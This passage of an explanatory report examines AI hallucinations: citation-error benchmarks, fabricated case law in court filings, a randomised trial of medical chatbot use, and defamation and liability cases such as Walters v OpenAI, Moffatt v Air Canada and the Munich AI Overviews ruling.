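| Content failures | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Right source, unsupported claim (calculated) | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

With search, Opus 4.5 misdescribed real sources about half as often as before and GPT-5.2-thinking almost as often, so these figures don't show a simple swap of one kind of error for the other. But the sceptics are right about the errors that remain. With search, about three quarters of Opus 4.5's failed claims and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2-thinking's cited a correctly identified source. Checking only that the sources exist would miss all of these.

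Some of the remaining failures look fixable. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results, so they had to describe papers they had not read in full. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between them. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read.

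In the three fields with citations, error rates also rose in later turns of a conversation, and models repeated about 4% to 20% of their incorrect references from the first turn. Retrieval does not automatically prevent this, because the model also reads its own earlier answers.

The absolute error rates depend on the questions and the judge. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, and half of the research questions were based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, by contrast, GPT-5-thinking with web search was right 95.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues' judge failed a reference for a wrong year or page number, and failed a claim if the source supported only part of it, so some of the failed claims were probably true. On a sample of about 120 claims, all about research papers, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of reference decisions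 and 87.9% of content decisions. The humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. An error rate of 30% could easily be a few points too high or too low, but the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the large drop in reference failures.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer the leading models, and their successors may read sources more accurately, but a more recent test suggests that subtle legal errors persist. Harvey, a legal AI software company, tested briefs written by AI models, some of which could search Free Law Project's case collection. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. Citing an overturned decision as current law misinforms the reader even though the case is real, whereas dropping an argument is bad legal work but not a false statement.

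### What court records can show

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in November 2026. Robert reports 462 from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. The 19% drop from the first quarter to the third fits Charlotin's view that better tools are reducing the problem.

Part of that drop may come from delays in finding cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By November, it listed about 1,406 from before April and 435 from the second quarter. If the quarters follow decision dates, and courts issued those 435 decisions at an even pace, about 1,630 of the listed cases dated from 17 May or earlier. Charlotin must have added roughly 175 of them after that day. A similar backlog in November could account for much of the apparent fall, especially the low fourth-quarter figure.

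A British tracker, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, gives a gloomier impression. It reached 100 entries in late October, when Lee added thirteen. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. But this is a running total, which can rise even as new cases become less frequent, and some entries may concern the same judgment. Lee also includes suspected and disputed incidents, whereas Charlotin mostly requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on invented material.

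Both collections miss errors that nobody noticed or that a court did not mention. There could be many, judging by scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. Courts probably catch a larger share because opposing lawyers look for mistakes, but those lawyers will spot an invented case more easily than a subtle misreading of a real one.

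The counts should also be compared with the number of AI-assisted filings, because more people now use AI to write legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the researchers found almost no sign of AI drafting in 2022, but by 2026 they found it in over a third of the complaints they examined. The exact share is uncertain, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. If AI use is rising while detected errors fall, the error rate per AI-assisted filing is falling faster than the raw counts suggest. That would support Charlotin, but the same pattern could appear without any improvement in the models if lawyers have learned to look up their citations.

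Another possibility, which *Texas Lawyer* raised in November 2026, is that subtler errors are replacing fake citations. The tests of web search make this plausible, but the total number of cases can't confirm it. Charlotin's database labels fabricated, misquoted and misrepresented cases separately, so a rising share of misrepresented cases would be better evidence. That share would probably still understate the change, because misrepresentation is the hardest of the three to detect.

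Invented cases still appear in court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### The duty to check

US courts hold whoever files a document responsible for checking it. Using AI does not in itself violate Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or similar state rules, but anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing.

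In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware fee dispute told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the result, and filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explained in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the correction removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. It still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that company leaders' financial interests usually align with those of the company. *Perconti* does not contain that idea. It concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

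Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer in the case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying it himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize his firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output.

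Courts don't always punish everyone who breaches this duty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over false AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

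Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. They account for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database, by UNC Law Library's count, and 64% of Lee's UK entries. They can use a free lookup tool to check whether a case exists. To catch a content failure, they have to read the judgment and understand what the court decided, which is often the help they wanted from the AI.

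## Who answers for false health advice and false claims about people

Courts can require lawyers to check AI output because lawyers sign their filings. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache doesn't sign anything, and someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never see the conversation. There are two main views about who should bear the loss when such people are harmed.

One view is that users know these systems make mistakes and must check what they read. OpenAI took this position when Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued the company over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists warnings at sign-up, in the terms of use and directly below the box where users type. The company's expert witness added that no developer can check the facts in every answer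 as the model writes it, and that trying to do so would weaken the product's main benefits.

The other view is that whoever makes or deploys a system must answer for what it tells people. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues this in a complaint against OpenAI, and a Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion about an airline's chatbot. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes the objection that a company can't spread false information and then "add a small disclaimer".

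The first view assumes that people who have read a warning can tell which statements are wrong.

### Whether users can catch the errors

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised study of how well people use medical advice from chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

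The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

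| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

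The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded somewhat less than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which participants did 43% of the time overall. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Much of the drop from the first row to the third comes from poor communication. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them gave more symptoms later. Even when the model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

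The models also gave bad advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a UK participant an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Even when given the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong course of action in more than four cases out of ten.

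The lists of conditions give the most direct evidence on whether users can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Their selection was only slightly better than the models' suggestions taken together. A condition missing from the list isn't necessarily a false statement, since a chatbot can reasonably mention an unlikely possibility.

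These results weaken the first view, although the study did not compare people who saw warnings with people who did not. *New sources of inaccuracy?* notes that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. The results don't fully support the second view either, because a developer is less clearly at fault when a user leaves out a crucial symptom. Doctors deal with that problem by asking questions, and Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots for patients will need similar skills.

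The study ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will too. In this study, neither exam scores nor simulated patients reliably predicted how well real users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Only a new trial with human participants can show how much the newer models help.

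### A poisoning case and invented transcripts

In 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described an injury linked to a chatbot in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to see and hear things that were not there. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital.

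The doctors never saw the man's conversation, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true statement about chemistry and misapplied it. In that case, the repository's overreliance category, 5.1, fits at least as well as 3.1.

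Readers sometimes have nothing to check an AI system's output against. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia.

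A person with the recording can find such errors by listening, but the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose Whisper-based tool transcribes medical consultations, erased the original audio. A doctor who reads the transcript soon after the appointment may remember what the patient said, but a different doctor who reads it a year later has no way to check it, even with a clear warning.

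### Why Walters lost

The false claim about Walters came from a conversation in May 2023. Frederick Riehl edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had just sued the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation, he gave it only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. After further requests, it produced a summary in which the foundation was suing Walters for "defrauding and embezzling funds". The real complaint did not accuse Walters of anything.

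Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, ABA Journal reports. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) counts three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

The first ground was that the statement had no defamatory meaning. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen the warnings and had received fictional answers before. He also had the real complaint and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also told him it had no information about the period when the foundation filed the complaint.

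The second ground was fault. Walters had to show at least negligence, but he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

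The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume that a false statement caused harm, but on a matter of public concern they do so only if the plaintiff shows actual malice.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is good, but it works best when the listener believes the gossip, and Riehl didn't. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases where a reader knows nothing about the subject and believes the answer. Goldman also sees a problem with judging care by industry practice, since OpenAI is large enough to set much of that practice itself.

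### Whether a disclaimer satisfies European data protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which could make the rest more believable to anyone who knew him slightly. The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, helps explain why models make such errors about little-known people.

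The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI warns in its terms that output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this as an admission that the company can't comply.

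A disclaimer may matter less here than it did in *Walters* because the GDPR duty concerns whether the data are accurate, whatever the reader believes. Holmen also doesn't have to prove that he lost money. OpenAI's best reply is probably that the law requires reasonable steps and judges accuracy by the purpose the data are used for. It could argue that its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors meet that standard. OpenAI told the BBC (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*) that it had since improved accuracy by adding online search. The complaint accepts that search may make a repeat less likely but objects that the original conversation remains.

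noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and retrain the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. Those are different remedies. Deleting a stored conversation leaves the model unchanged, so it could produce the same story again. noyb also suggests a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The complaint is still pending. noyb filed it in Norway in March 2025 and argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT, partly because noyb expected Ireland's Data Protection Commission not to act. But by June 2025 the Irish commission was in charge of the case, according to noyb's case log. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy also moved to Ireland and was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

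### Why Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's advice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

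Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. The tribunal found a duty because Moffatt was a customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

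The decision clearly supports the second view, but its scope is limited. Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about the airline's own policy, which the airline could easily have checked. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms that it said protected it, and nothing in the decision indicates that the chatbot carried a warning. The airline also did not explain how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the error may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model.

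The *Moffatt* decision is compatible with *Walters*. Moffatt believed a false statement and lost money because of it, while Riehl did not believe the false statement about Walters, and Walters lost nothing.

### The suits against Google

A German case, LG München I (2026), comes closer to testing the two views directly. A Munich regional court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishers complained about the overviews shown for searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews gave the answer "yes" and described subscription traps and charges for phone calls that never took place. This was a content failure with serious consequences, because the overviews confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and the first source listed, an article by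 a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The overview gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

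German courts usually require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, since it can't be expected to investigate every page it lists. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the summaries were Google's own statements, so the publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

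The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. This was a preliminary injunction, which did not require proof of fault under German law. The publishers were not seeking damages. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal. In an earlier case in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the one in question was not false.

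American courts have not gone as far. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue his suit against Google. According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Adams applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. Google may still win the case. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, so that case produced no ruling on liability.

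Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and that the chatbot told him so. Adams declined to dismiss this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory deserves scepticism, because ChatGPT also confirmed that the fake *Varghese* case was real. If the theory were true, the case would no longer be about accidental falsehoods.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case that it suffered actual harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

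### Which rulings would settle the dispute

In the United States, the most useful ruling would be on a false statement that readers believed and that cost its subject money. Wolf River's suit is such a case if its allegations are true. If an appeals court ruled that general warnings defeat even this kind of claim, that would largely settle the dispute in favor of the first view. If it ruled that they don't, future cases would probably depend on negligence.

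Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would do. A plaintiff today could offer evidence that models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they could decline, and that web search can greatly reduce invented references. A company that chose a less cautious design might then have to explain why. This would not make companies liable for every error, the result Cason wanted to avoid.

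In Europe, the Munich appeal could settle whether Google is responsible for its summaries as its own statements. It is unlikely to settle what the GDPR requires, because the regulation protects people and the plaintiffs were companies. The Irish commission's decision on Holmen's complaint could settle that, particularly if the commission rules on whether warnings and general improvements count as "every reasonable step".

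None of these cases involves a physical injury from false health advice. A court hearing such a case might ask, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, whether the person reasonably relied on the chatbot. Warnings would weaken the patient's case, though evidence that ordinary people struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones would help it. The court would also need the full conversation to tell whether the chatbot gave false advice or the patient left out something important.
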